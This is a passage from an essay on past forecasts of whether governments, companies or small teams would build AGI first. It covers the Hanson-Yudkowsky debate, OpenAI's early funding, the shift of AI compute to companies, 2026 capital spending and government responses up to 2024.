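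Joy feared small groups and individuals more than companies. He thought the new technologies would let "individuals or small groups" cause accidents or commit abuses on a scale once possible only for states, because the technologies would require knowledge but not large facilities or rare raw materials. He proposed that everyone give up the most dangerous research, but admitted that checking compliance would take inspections like those for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale, and that companies would resist them to protect trade secrets.

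His two expectations are hard to reconcile for AI. If knowledge alone were enough, companies would struggle to stay ahead of a determined amateur for long. He may have meant that companies would invent the technology and malicious individuals would then copy it, which is consistent. But the companies with the strongest AI models have needed very large facilities to train them, so he was closer to right about who would develop the technology than about how little equipment it would take.

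### A brain in a box in a basement

The view that a small team might build AGI on its own is mostly associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

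In 2011 Yudkowsky described a scenario he called "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed from someone else. In this scenario, a programming team much like the teams then hoping to build AGI combines some deep new insights with published science and works in private for a while. The team builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows.

The scenario depends on insight mattering far more than resources. Yudkowsky drew his evidence for this largely from biology. Humans and chimpanzees split only about five million years ago, which he thought was too little time for evolution to redesign the brain, and the two species have almost exactly the same brain areas. Yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science and hardly take part in the economy. A small difference in design apparently mattered more than any amount of experience. Adding more brains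 of the old design does not make up for it either. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, he said, but four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human. He guessed that about ten major insights into the nature of intelligence remained to be discovered, definitely not one and not a thousand, but acknowledged that this guess was intuitive.

In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said "I'm not very afraid of the government", because he did not think one could solve AI by throwing either people or computers at it. He thought it required finding bright enough researchers and leaving them alone, whereas a state agency would want a progress report in two years to justify whoever had approved the grant. As far as he could tell, "what happens when the government tries to develop AI is nothing", though he allowed that this might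 change over the following decades. He said that governments got results when they funded long-term research and failed when they set up a big project to build something.

Most of the argument for a state takeover does not apply to this scenario, because it combines two of Tomasik's exceptions, sudden progress and hidden developers. Yudkowsky also said the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private while hoping everyone else would publish theirs.

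Yudkowsky was not certain that his own institute, MIRI, would be the one to build AGI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), notes of a discussion that October, he said the work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement". But he also said he had never had much hope of going to a random AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe.

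### Hanson's reply

Hanson argued against the premise with a thought experiment. He imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. It keeps its improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Most investors would not believe this, and Hanson asked why anyone should believe the same story about a small team with an AI.

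Hanson also used the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and who assembled a skilled team to do it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing, email and linked documents. Although the team was far ahead of its time, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and it broke up, without becoming radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

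Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had improved the wrong thing. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the collected volume, explains the point with arithmetic. If a team's tools make one part of its work 50% better, and that part accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team gets 2.5% better overall, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the part accounts for half of the team's performance, the team gets 25% better, and the process has a much better chance of continuing. A tool for copying and pasting text speeds up only a tiny share of intellectual work, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own thinking would speed up nearly all of it.

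The same arithmetic is a problem for ordinary small teams. A group that produces 1% of the progress it relies on, and takes the rest from the outside world, gains only half a percent from becoming 50% more productive. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depended on the AI doing most of the relevant research itself. That is a demanding condition, and the two men disagreed about how soon a new AI could meet it.

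For Hanson, the answer depended on whether a mind's power comes from its design or its contents, and he thought it came mostly from its contents. He said New York's roads and subways are badly placed, but a better-planned city in the desert would attract few residents, because what makes a city good is lots of people doing lots of specific things there. He argued that a mind likewise needs a vast stock of knowledge, routines and strategies, and that a program starting with almost nothing would take a long time to acquire one. Yudkowsky replied that the right design might include a master trick for learning faster, like the scientific method.

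Hanson also argued that pioneers had gained less with each major economic change. The first farmers in Europe seem to have contributed only 20–50% of the later population, because their neighbours copied them. Western Europe started the Industrial Revolution, but its share of the world's people fell from about 18% in 1500 to about 4%, though it did gain more in wealth. He attributed this to information leaking more easily and to regions depending on one another. When LessWrong readers returned to these posts in *[SEQ RERUN] A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, one objected that the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in August 1945 had been an ubertool. Another pointed out that the United States was not a small team.

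Hanson instead expected something closer to an industry. He thought the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, software copies of particular human brains. Once the news got out, investors would put large sums into the race, and he found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. Some project would start selling its emulations when they became cheaper than wages, and it might then spend months or years getting regulators' approval and persuading customers. The leader might make many trillions for its shareholders without taking over the world. Hanson gave the basement scenario a small chance, but he thought somebody ought to be working on it and was happy for Yudkowsky to do so.

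So far Hanson has been closer to right than Yudkowsky on this point, though not on the details. The leading companies have paying customers, shareholders and close rivals, much as he described, but they did not take the lead by copying brains. Byrnes (2025) notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that the basement scenario involved very little computing power. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later LessWrong post comparing their predictions, wrote that computing power had turned out to be "way more important" than Yudkowsky realised. A defender of the basement scenario can still argue that the decisive insight is yet to come and will make the big models look wasteful.

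Yudkowsky's low opinion of government projects has held up better than his reason for it, which was that resources did not matter much. If resources do matter, small teams are at a disadvantage, but governments benefit as well as companies, so resources alone do not explain why companies took the lead.

### Arguments over talent and scale in 2013

By late 2013 some of Yudkowsky's own readers doubted the small-team view. In the LessWrong post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a MIRI donor was puzzled by Yudkowsky's apparent belief that an organisation as small as MIRI could beat Google or the US Department of Defense. The donor thought people habitually credit single geniuses with the work of large groups. Many picture Einstein as the inventor of the atomic bomb, but he supplied only part of the theory, and the Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people. Scientists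 increasingly share Nobel Prizes, and single-author papers have almost disappeared.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, largely agreed about the easiest route. He suspected that it was "to just throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem", and said that Larry Page of Google was trying exactly that. He did not expect it to work yet, but he thought China, the NSA, Google or Goldman Sachs might well succeed with the computers and researchers available 35 years later. He still hoped that MIRI and its allies could get there first by recruiting people with rare philosophical ability, whom he thought the big organisations were not looking for. He cared whether the organisation was big or small and whether the result would be safe, and he did not choose between governments and companies.

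The choice between companies and governments did come up in discussion of talent. In the comments on Tomasik's December 2013 post, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, one person thought engineers would take a lower salary at Google over a higher one from the government, arguing that smart people generally care more, past a certain amount of pay, about what they are working towards and how clever their colleagues are. Someone replied that it was hard to know how much of Google's appeal came from doing good and how much from simply being Google, and that the average Google project might not improve the world more than the average government programme that needs top programmers.

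Another commenter doubted that governments could recognise talent at all, since they do not earn their money through skill in the market. A reader replied that in his experience the most capable scientists all worked for government organisations, and that most fundamental research happens at public institutions on public grants because private firms have too little reason to pay for it. Nobody in the thread had data. Public laboratories were a natural place to look for AGI if it was a problem in basic science, but if it was largely a matter of engineering and scale, it made more sense to look where the best programmers wanted to work, which in 2013 was plainly not the civil service.

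### How common the government forecast was

The expectation that a government would build AGI first was common but never dominant. It was strongest among people who approached AI through war and strategy, such as de Garis and Tomasik. Yudkowsky's circle leaned towards the view that a small team would build it. Byrnes recalls that such scenarios were "pretty common" a decade or two before he wrote, especially because of Yudkowsky's advocacy. Technologists from industry, judging by Joy, seem to have assumed that companies would do the work. The groups overlapped and argued on the same websites, and some people, such as Muehlhauser, took several of these possibilities seriously at once.

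More people probably expected a state to step in before AGI was finished, though no poll measured this. They could believe it and still expect industry to do most of the building. Bostrom expected a state to step in, as did some of his readers who thought a company would lead.

These forecasts came from a small community. The Oxford and Washington surveys drew 56 responses between them. An online survey by the entrepreneur Bruce Klein in 2007 drew 888, but it asked only when AI would surpass human intelligence. Mainstream researchers had little reason to wonder who would build such a system. In a 2006 poll of a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, 41% said computers would need more than fifty years to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

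## How companies came to have the money, chips and researchers

Altman's 2015 remark that a serious government would out-resource any company was reasonable at the time, because a government could have matched the private effort for very little money. OpenAI, the laboratory he helped to found that December, raised less than $45 million in donations from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). DARPA had spent about seven times that total on Strategic Computing a generation earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $2 billion a day on buildings and equipment, largely for AI. Companies could spend this much because AI began to earn them money long before anyone could call it general.

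### Chips that gamers had paid for

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly contest for programs that label photographs. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a great many numerical weights. Their network's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the test photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for playing computer games.

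The cards worked because drawing a moving scene and training a neural network both require repeating simple calculations, for millions of pixels or millions of weights at once. Gamers had already paid for years of work on such chips, so nobody had to persuade an investor or a ministry to develop a special processor before neural networks had proved useful. The Toronto method got cheaper whenever a chip company released a better card for gamers, whereas Japan's ICOT, with its purpose-built machines, had gained little when ordinary computers improved.

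### The web companies and DeepMind

Any university or government could have bought the same cards, but a few web companies were much better placed to use them. They had enormous stores of text, pictures and records of what people clicked on, as well as data centres built for search, shopping and advertising. Some rented out their spare capacity, and by 2019 Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 68% of the world market for rented computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) partly attributes America's later dominance in AI hardware to this lead.

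Web companies could also use modest improvements immediately. A network that is slightly better at recognising speech or predicting which adverts people will click on is worth a great deal to a firm with a billion users, even if it can do nothing else. Google therefore had reason to hire the Toronto team whether or not it believed in AGI, and it did so in 2013 by buying their small company.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, with no product to sell. Musk was an early investor. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 million or more, and the British government did not stop the sale. The price was about what MITI had spent on the whole Fifth Generation project. DeepMind had been fairly close in size and ambition to the small team in Yudkowsky's basement scenario, but within four years it belonged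 to one of the world's largest owners of computers.

### OpenAI's private Manhattan Project

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

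Forecasters who wrote about an AI Manhattan Project in 2009 or 2011 meant a government programme, whereas Altman meant perhaps fifty of the best researchers, working with start-up-like pay for a non-profit that would hold the technology on the world's behalf. In his proposal, the state's only role was to regulate the project. The feared rival was also a company. In a message from the trial documents collected in The Tech Emails Files, Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, acknowledged Musk's concern that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship".

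Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk told them that this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion and let him cover any shortfall. The non-profit raised far less than that. Two months after the launch, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years.

At that point the founders did not think money was the main obstacle. In February 2016 Sutskever emailed Musk that the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that massive computer clusters helped but mattered less. By June 2017 he was putting more emphasis on computing power, and he explained why in another email. A big cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments side by side but could not speed up a single large one, so an academic group could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned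 to use hundreds of chips on one experiment, so a laboratory could run an experiment a hundred times bigger than a single machine allowed, in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster on which anyone could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

This change did more than any other to decide who could take part, because a clever group with a few graphics cards no longer had a real chance. A group now needed thousands of chips and the money to replace them every few years. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's between 15,000 and 20,000. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000, which he thought would cost $12 million over the next year. He also guessed that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. By March 2025, Musk's later AI company, xAI, had put an estimated $7 billion of hardware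 into a single machine.

OpenAI's leaders worked out in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they could hope to raise in donations. They and Musk agreed that they needed a profit-making arm but not on who would run it. Musk wanted control, or a merger with Tesla, and he left in February 2018. That December he told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company inside the non-profit, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their stake, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Musk sued over the change, and a jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

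Microsoft had commercial reasons to fund OpenAI. In 2016 it offered the laboratory $60 million of computing for $10 million, provided that OpenAI helped promote Microsoft's cloud service to developers. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft soon offered a version without them, but the first offer helps explain the company's interest. Unlike a donor, a cloud company that supports an AI laboratory gains a large customer and an advertisement to other customers, so a firm with data centres to fill can sensibly support a laboratory that loses money.

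An exchange from July 2017 suggests that the people building OpenAI did not expect it to stay private. Musk sent his colleagues a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a research non-profit until the end of 2017, a company doing research and hardware from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". The company was formed about a year later than planned, and the government project still has no date.

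### What researchers cost

The OpenAI emails contain real salaries, which are much further apart than the invented ones that Tomasik's readers compared in 2013. OpenAI first offered its founding staff $175,000 each. It added $100,000 the day after the launch, having heard that DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers. In February 2016 Brockman listed for Musk what rivals were paying. One researcher received $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year from Google, and another was on $800,000 at Facebook. Facebook had also verbally offered a third person about $1.25 million a year. Ordinary US civil-service pay was capped at about $160,000 that year.

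The list covers only a handful of people, and Brockman had reason to mention the high figures because he was asking whether OpenAI should offer more. Some of those people turned the money down. OpenAI's founders took less than they could have earned elsewhere, and Altman told Musk that they were "motivated by the mission". That partly supports the reader who thought engineers cared about what they were working towards once they had enough to live on.

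A government could also have appealed to a mission, as the United States did at Los Alamos, and avoided its own pay scales by hiring through a contractor. But the contractor would have had to compete for researchers in the same job market. It would also have had to offer them the computers they needed, and after 2017 access to computers mattered about as much as salary. A specialist who wanted to run the largest experiments had to work somewhere with thousands of chips available, which by then usually meant a company.

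### How products paid for larger models

In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a program that could write fluent text on almost any subject. GitHub, a software site owned by Microsoft, used OpenAI's technology to build Copilot, an assistant for programmers, in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Pilz and colleagues describe a reinforcing cycle that followed, in which demonstrations like these brought in investment, which paid for more and better chips. The chips made more capable models possible, and those attracted more users and then more investment.

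Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, went through this cycle very fast. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitting that at the start "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money". The company took in $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 and more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to investor documents that Fortune (2026) described. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, according to the research firm Sacra, which used Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. Much of the growth came from selling to businesses. Claude Code, a tool that writes software, went on general sale in May 2025. According to Anthropic (2026), it was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year by early 2026, when the company was raising $30 billion from investors at a valuation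 of $380 billion.

Sales could not have funded the atomic bomb in this way. A company running the Manhattan Project would have had nothing to sell in 1943 or 1944, and only one lawful customer in 1945. An unfinished bomb was useless even to the government, so someone had to pay for the whole project in advance, and in 1944 that was Congress. But a model that falls far short of AGI can still draft letters and find mistakes in code. Its developer can sell it while working on the next one, and customers find out at each stage whether the money has bought anything useful.

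But sales do not yet cover costs. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Anthropic made a small operating profit that quarter but lost $567 million in the next.

So investors, like Congress in 1944, are paying largely for something that does not exist yet. But they can follow the sales of current models, and each of them can stop paying. If investors lost faith, the laboratories with the biggest losses would have to cut back quickly. A government programme funded by Congress does not need customers, but it can lose its budget too. Strategic Computing did, and it had no sales to fall back on.

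### Who owned the computers

The best measurement of the shift from public to private hardware is by Pilz and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They used company announcements, existing rankings and automated web searches to list about 500 AI supercomputers that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. They included machines that had chips suitable for training large models and at least 1% of the performance of the strongest machine at the time. They classed ownership as private, public (a government or university) or mixed, and counted a private project as mixed if a government had paid for more than a quarter of it.

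By this count, companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The list covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, and its coverage is uneven, with about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's. A single large addition could change the totals. But governments publish far more about their computers than companies do, so most of the missing machines are probably private, and the true shift was probably larger.

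The leading public supercomputers grew 1.9 times more powerful each year, while the leading company ones grew 2.7 times more powerful. At those rates, a company machine that started level with a public one would be about eight times as powerful after six years. Governments had begun well ahead, but in 2025 the strongest public machine on the list, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. The hardware for Colossus had cost an estimated $7 billion, against $600 million for El Capitan.

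More computers alone do not seem to explain why companies took the lead. In June 2020, just after OpenAI published GPT-3, the strongest known supercomputer was Summit, which belonged to the US Department of Energy and had nearly 28,000 AI chips. Its successor at Oak Ridge, Frontier, led in 2022 and 2023, and a company's machine first took the top position in 2024. This ranking is somewhat uncertain because Google says very little about the machines it builds with its own chips and may have had a stronger one. But the US government clearly owned hardware of the right kind and scale several years before companies far outspent it. Summit and Frontier served scientists from many fields, and nobody there was trying to train the largest possible language model. The government lacked a project to use the hardware for this purpose and the researchers to carry one out.

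Model production also shifted to companies. Besiroglu and colleagues, cited by Pilz and colleagues, found that academic institutions produced about 65% of large-scale machine-learning models in 2012 and 10% in 2023. The timing fits Sutskever's account that universities could compete until the largest experiments became too big for them. Governments still had the biggest computers when companies overtook universities in model production, so the competitors that companies beat in the 2010s were mostly universities.

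### The Manhattan Project against 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the guidance that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta gave in October and finds that they expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital equipment in 2026. That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, or about $36 billion every sixteen days. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $36 billion in today's money, according to a Reuters figure cited by TechRadar.

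America was much poorer in 1944, so it is fairer to compare spending as a share of the economy. Spending on the bomb project peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service. In February 2026 the investment firm Apollo Global Management put the big cloud companies' spending for the year at $646 billion, or about 2% of GDP (Fortune, 2026). Those figures imply a GDP of around $32 trillion, which would make the October guidance about 2.3% of GDP, between five and six times the bomb project's peak share.

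That ratio is somewhat too high, because part of the money goes abroad and the companies would have spent a lot without the AI boom. Epoch AI uses 70% as the American share when it estimates spending on network switches, a figure it considers consistent with where the big cloud companies build. In 2022, mostly before ChatGPT, these four companies and the software firm Oracle spent $155 billion. Subtracting all of that and counting 70% of the rest leaves about $400 billion, or 1.2% of GDP. Even on these deliberately harsh assumptions, private spending on AI in the United States is about three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

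*America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026), from the economics newsletter Apricitas, gives a higher figure, 3.5% of GDP, for all American investment in software, computers and data centres. This measure is too broad to use here because it includes much ordinary business software.

If the United States started a national AGI project and gave it the same share of GDP that the bomb project received in its peak year, the project would get about $130 billion a year. According to Fitzgerald's figures, it would have less to spend than any one of the four companies.

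| Spender | Capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Imaginary national project at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | about $130 billion |

Federal research budgets are also much smaller than the companies' spending. The President's budget for fiscal 2026 requested $27 billion for the National Institutes of Health, about 15% of all the research and development money in the request, which puts the total for all fields at around $180 billion. Most of that was for the Department of Defense, and only a small part goes to AI research. Moving all of it to AI would have given the government about a quarter of what the four companies are spending on equipment, which doesn't include their researchers' salaries.

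A determined government might still be able to take the lead. The companies build dozens of machines to serve enormous numbers of customers, but a national project would need only one or a few, good enough to train the best model. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the leading machine would cost about $14 billion in mid-2026, which a project with $130 billion a year could afford several times over. Their trend reaches $200 billion by 2030, more than that project's entire annual budget. A late starter would also have to buy chips in a crowded market. Apricitas found early in 2026 that the price of computer memory had more than tripled in a year and computer prices were rising at close to their fastest pace on record.

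Altman's remark is partly right. A government could easily have outspent the companies in 2015, and the American government could probably still pay for a leading training machine in 2026. But the forecast depended on private budgets staying the same while a government decided whether to act. Measured from OpenAI's early donations, those budgets had risen several thousandfold by the time a government might have wanted to overtake the companies, and it would now have to spend at a wartime rate just to match Meta.

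### Public money behind private AI

Governments indirectly paid for a good deal of this. Public money helped train the scientists, funded decades of research on neural networks when industry had little interest, and subsidised chip factories. The University of Toronto is a public university, and the 2012 result came from a field in which academic institutions still did most of the large-scale work. DARPA had paid for research on parallel computing and speech recognition in the 1980s, and for the network on which the web companies later built their businesses. The Department of Energy was buying tens of thousands of AI chips while most companies were still experimenting.

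Chip subsidies matter less than they appear to. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for building and expanding semiconductor factories in the United States, and Apricitas credits it with helping to push American chip production to a record. But the four big companies spend that much in under three weeks. Most computers going into American data centres also come from abroad, chiefly Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia, so the new factories can have contributed little to the machines that trained today's models.

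Trade policy has probably helped more. The Trump administration exempted computers and their parts from its tariffs. In November 2025, nearly $42 billion of them entered the country duty-free, more than 16% of all American goods imports that month. If a 20% tariff had applied and imports had held up, the companies would have paid more than $8 billion that month. It is debatable whether the exemption counts as public support, since the government only refrained from imposing a tax it had just introduced. But it chose to spare this industry and not most others, which is a way of supporting private AI development without running it.

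Research grants and training are the strongest part of the objection, because companies would hardly have paid for them. A firm gets little from funding a professor when the ideas may take thirty years to work and anyone can then read them. But published research was as open to governments as to Google, and a ministry could have hired the graduates. Public science explains why there was a field of AI to invest in, but not why companies, rather than the states that had paid for the science, used it to build the strongest systems.

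The location of the leading laboratories separates the two explanations fairly well. If public science had decided who led, these laboratories ought to be spread among the countries that funded it, including Canada, whose universities produced the 2012 result, and Britain, which produced DeepMind. Instead, the frontier moved to where the big web companies and their investors were. Toronto's three prizewinners went to work for Google within a year of their result, and DeepMind had an American owner within four years of its founding. Apricitas finds that investment in computers in Canada and Britain is still below its 2022 peak, and sees no sharp rise in the European Union or Japan.

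When a state funds and directs a programme, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, it decides what to build and owns the result. The grants behind neural networks gave governments no say over what OpenAI or Google did with the idea, and the agencies that awarded them were not trying to build AGI. The forecast that a state would build AGI first has so far failed, and this indirect funding doesn't change that. The officials who paid for the science learned of the results much as everyone else did, after the companies had published them.

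## What governments knew and why they did not start a programme

Bostrom expected that once respected scientists thought superintelligence might be close, governments would watch the leading AI projects and then take one over. By 2024 many respected researchers did take superintelligence seriously, and more than two dozen governments had signed a declaration that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm. As far as outsiders can tell, none had seized an AI company or started a national project to build AGI.

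### What MIRI expected of officials

In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI gave an argument for trusting leaders, which he credited to Carl Shulman and did not accept himself. The argument is that visible signs will probably precede human-level AI, since performance in fields such as vision and speech mostly improves smoothly, and that leaders who see the signs will probably take precautions, as they did over asteroids. It adds that leaders can find out what the best experts think by simple means, such as looking at who has won a Nobel prize. Muehlhauser put the chance of no visible signs above 10%, and he thought leaders often fail to act even after plenty of warning.

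That year MIRI also asked Jonah Sinick, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, to look at how officials had handled comparable events. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that would make a past case a good guide. In such a case, the threat arrives at an unpredictable time, the world has little experience of it, and a good outcome needs both global coordination and careful work in advance. Policy-makers also have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and failure would be a global disaster.

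Most of the cases were poor comparisons. Climate change was expected to hurt poor countries far more than the people making policy. Smallpox had existed for millennia before anyone organised to eradicate it. The highest estimate of the damage from solar storms was $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone roughly $13 trillion. Sinick looked only briefly at the Cuban missile crisis and ozone-damaging chemicals, where governments may have moved surprisingly fast.

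The financial crisis was the most useful comparison. It hurt a broad range of people, including many in power, and they still failed to prevent it. Sinick concluded from one book, by the former Federal Reserve vice chairman Alan Blinder, that senior officials had dismissed warnings about unlikely disasters and that some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. He called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would cope with AI. He had sounded optimistic before these findings came out. In *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions that Muehlhauser published in June 2013, he pointed out that only two of the world's many thousands of nuclear weapons had ever been used.

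MIRI was asking whether officials would act wisely, not whether they would take over AI development. But an official who discounts unlikely disasters, or thinks they are someone else's job, will not start a Manhattan Project either. Two other contributors to the collection wrote more directly about what governments would do. Paul Christiano expected that AGI's approach would become fairly clear some time ahead, perhaps years, and that governments would grow more concerned as it did. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected a last-minute scramble to slow AI down, which would probably come too late. Neither described a government taking over the work.

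### Alarm and response from 2010 to 2024

The first surveys were small, and no government responded to them publicly. The blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed AI researchers in 2011 and 2012, and twenty of them gave full numerical forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, the median answers put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. Most interviewees thought human extinction from AI was implausible. Müller and Bostrom put similar questions to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave an even chance of human-level machines between 2040 and 2050, and the experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

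In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for more research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* argued that leaders in the field had helped to raise the subject, in response to journalists who often wrote as if only outsiders were worried.

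The Pentagon asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, four questions about AGI, one of which cited the letter. JASON's members heard from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who shared the letter's concerns, and from the president of the field's main professional association, but they were not persuaded. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reports that most computer scientists considered the supposed existential threats "at best uninformed". The members saw a revolution in AI but no sign of one in AGI, and they advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research "modest". All their briefings were unclassified, so their advice does not show what a secret programme might have been doing.

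The White House had reached much the same view in October 2016, when the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described the intelligence explosion accurately but said that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Officials thought machines with broad human-level intelligence were very unlikely within twenty years. Yet they also cited a survey in which half the researchers put at least an even chance on human-level AI by 2040, twenty-four years away. They handled the conflict by calling such predictions highly uncertain.

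They also argued that the right policies for the near and medium term would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. That is fair if the danger is an accident, because research on safety and security helps with today's systems too. The argument fails for anyone who believes that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, because the obvious policy is then to get there first. The council did not address that possibility.

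MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes an interview in which President Obama said that general AI might be three to five decades away, if it came at all, and that people would be able to see it coming. It also quotes public submissions to the White House. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and another professional group wrote that it was decades away and might never happen. Officials who dismissed the danger were therefore in line with what these scientific groups had told them.

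Over the next five years the US government became much more interested in AI, though mainly as a military and economic tool. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), writing that the Pentagon needed "to do much more, and move much faster". The team began with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and $70 million, according to the *Project Maven* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Its first job was to pick out 38 classes of objects in drone video, mostly for the war against Islamic State, the department said that summer. Bostrom had imagined agencies looking for projects close to a takeoff, which was not Maven's purpose.

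Congress then created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with Work as vice chair. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, published with its final report in March 2021, warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The Washington Times (2021) reported that the commissioners asked for $40 billion as a "modest down payment". They also worried that only the largest companies and countries had the resources for breakthroughs. The commissioners took the technology very seriously, but they wanted the government to work with industry and wrote that it could not do the job alone.

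ChatGPT brought the subject to a much wider audience in late 2022. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American charity, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures supplied the public warning from prestigious scientists that Bostrom's sequence may have required.

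Governments responded within six months. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 calculations, well above what any known model had then used, and to share the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Later that week, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test the strongest models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before release.

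| Years | What scientists said | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | In small surveys, the median expert gave an even chance of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050 | No public response |
| 2015–2016 | An open letter asked for safety research; professional bodies told the White House that most researchers doubted superintelligence | The Pentagon consulted JASON; the White House set superintelligence aside |
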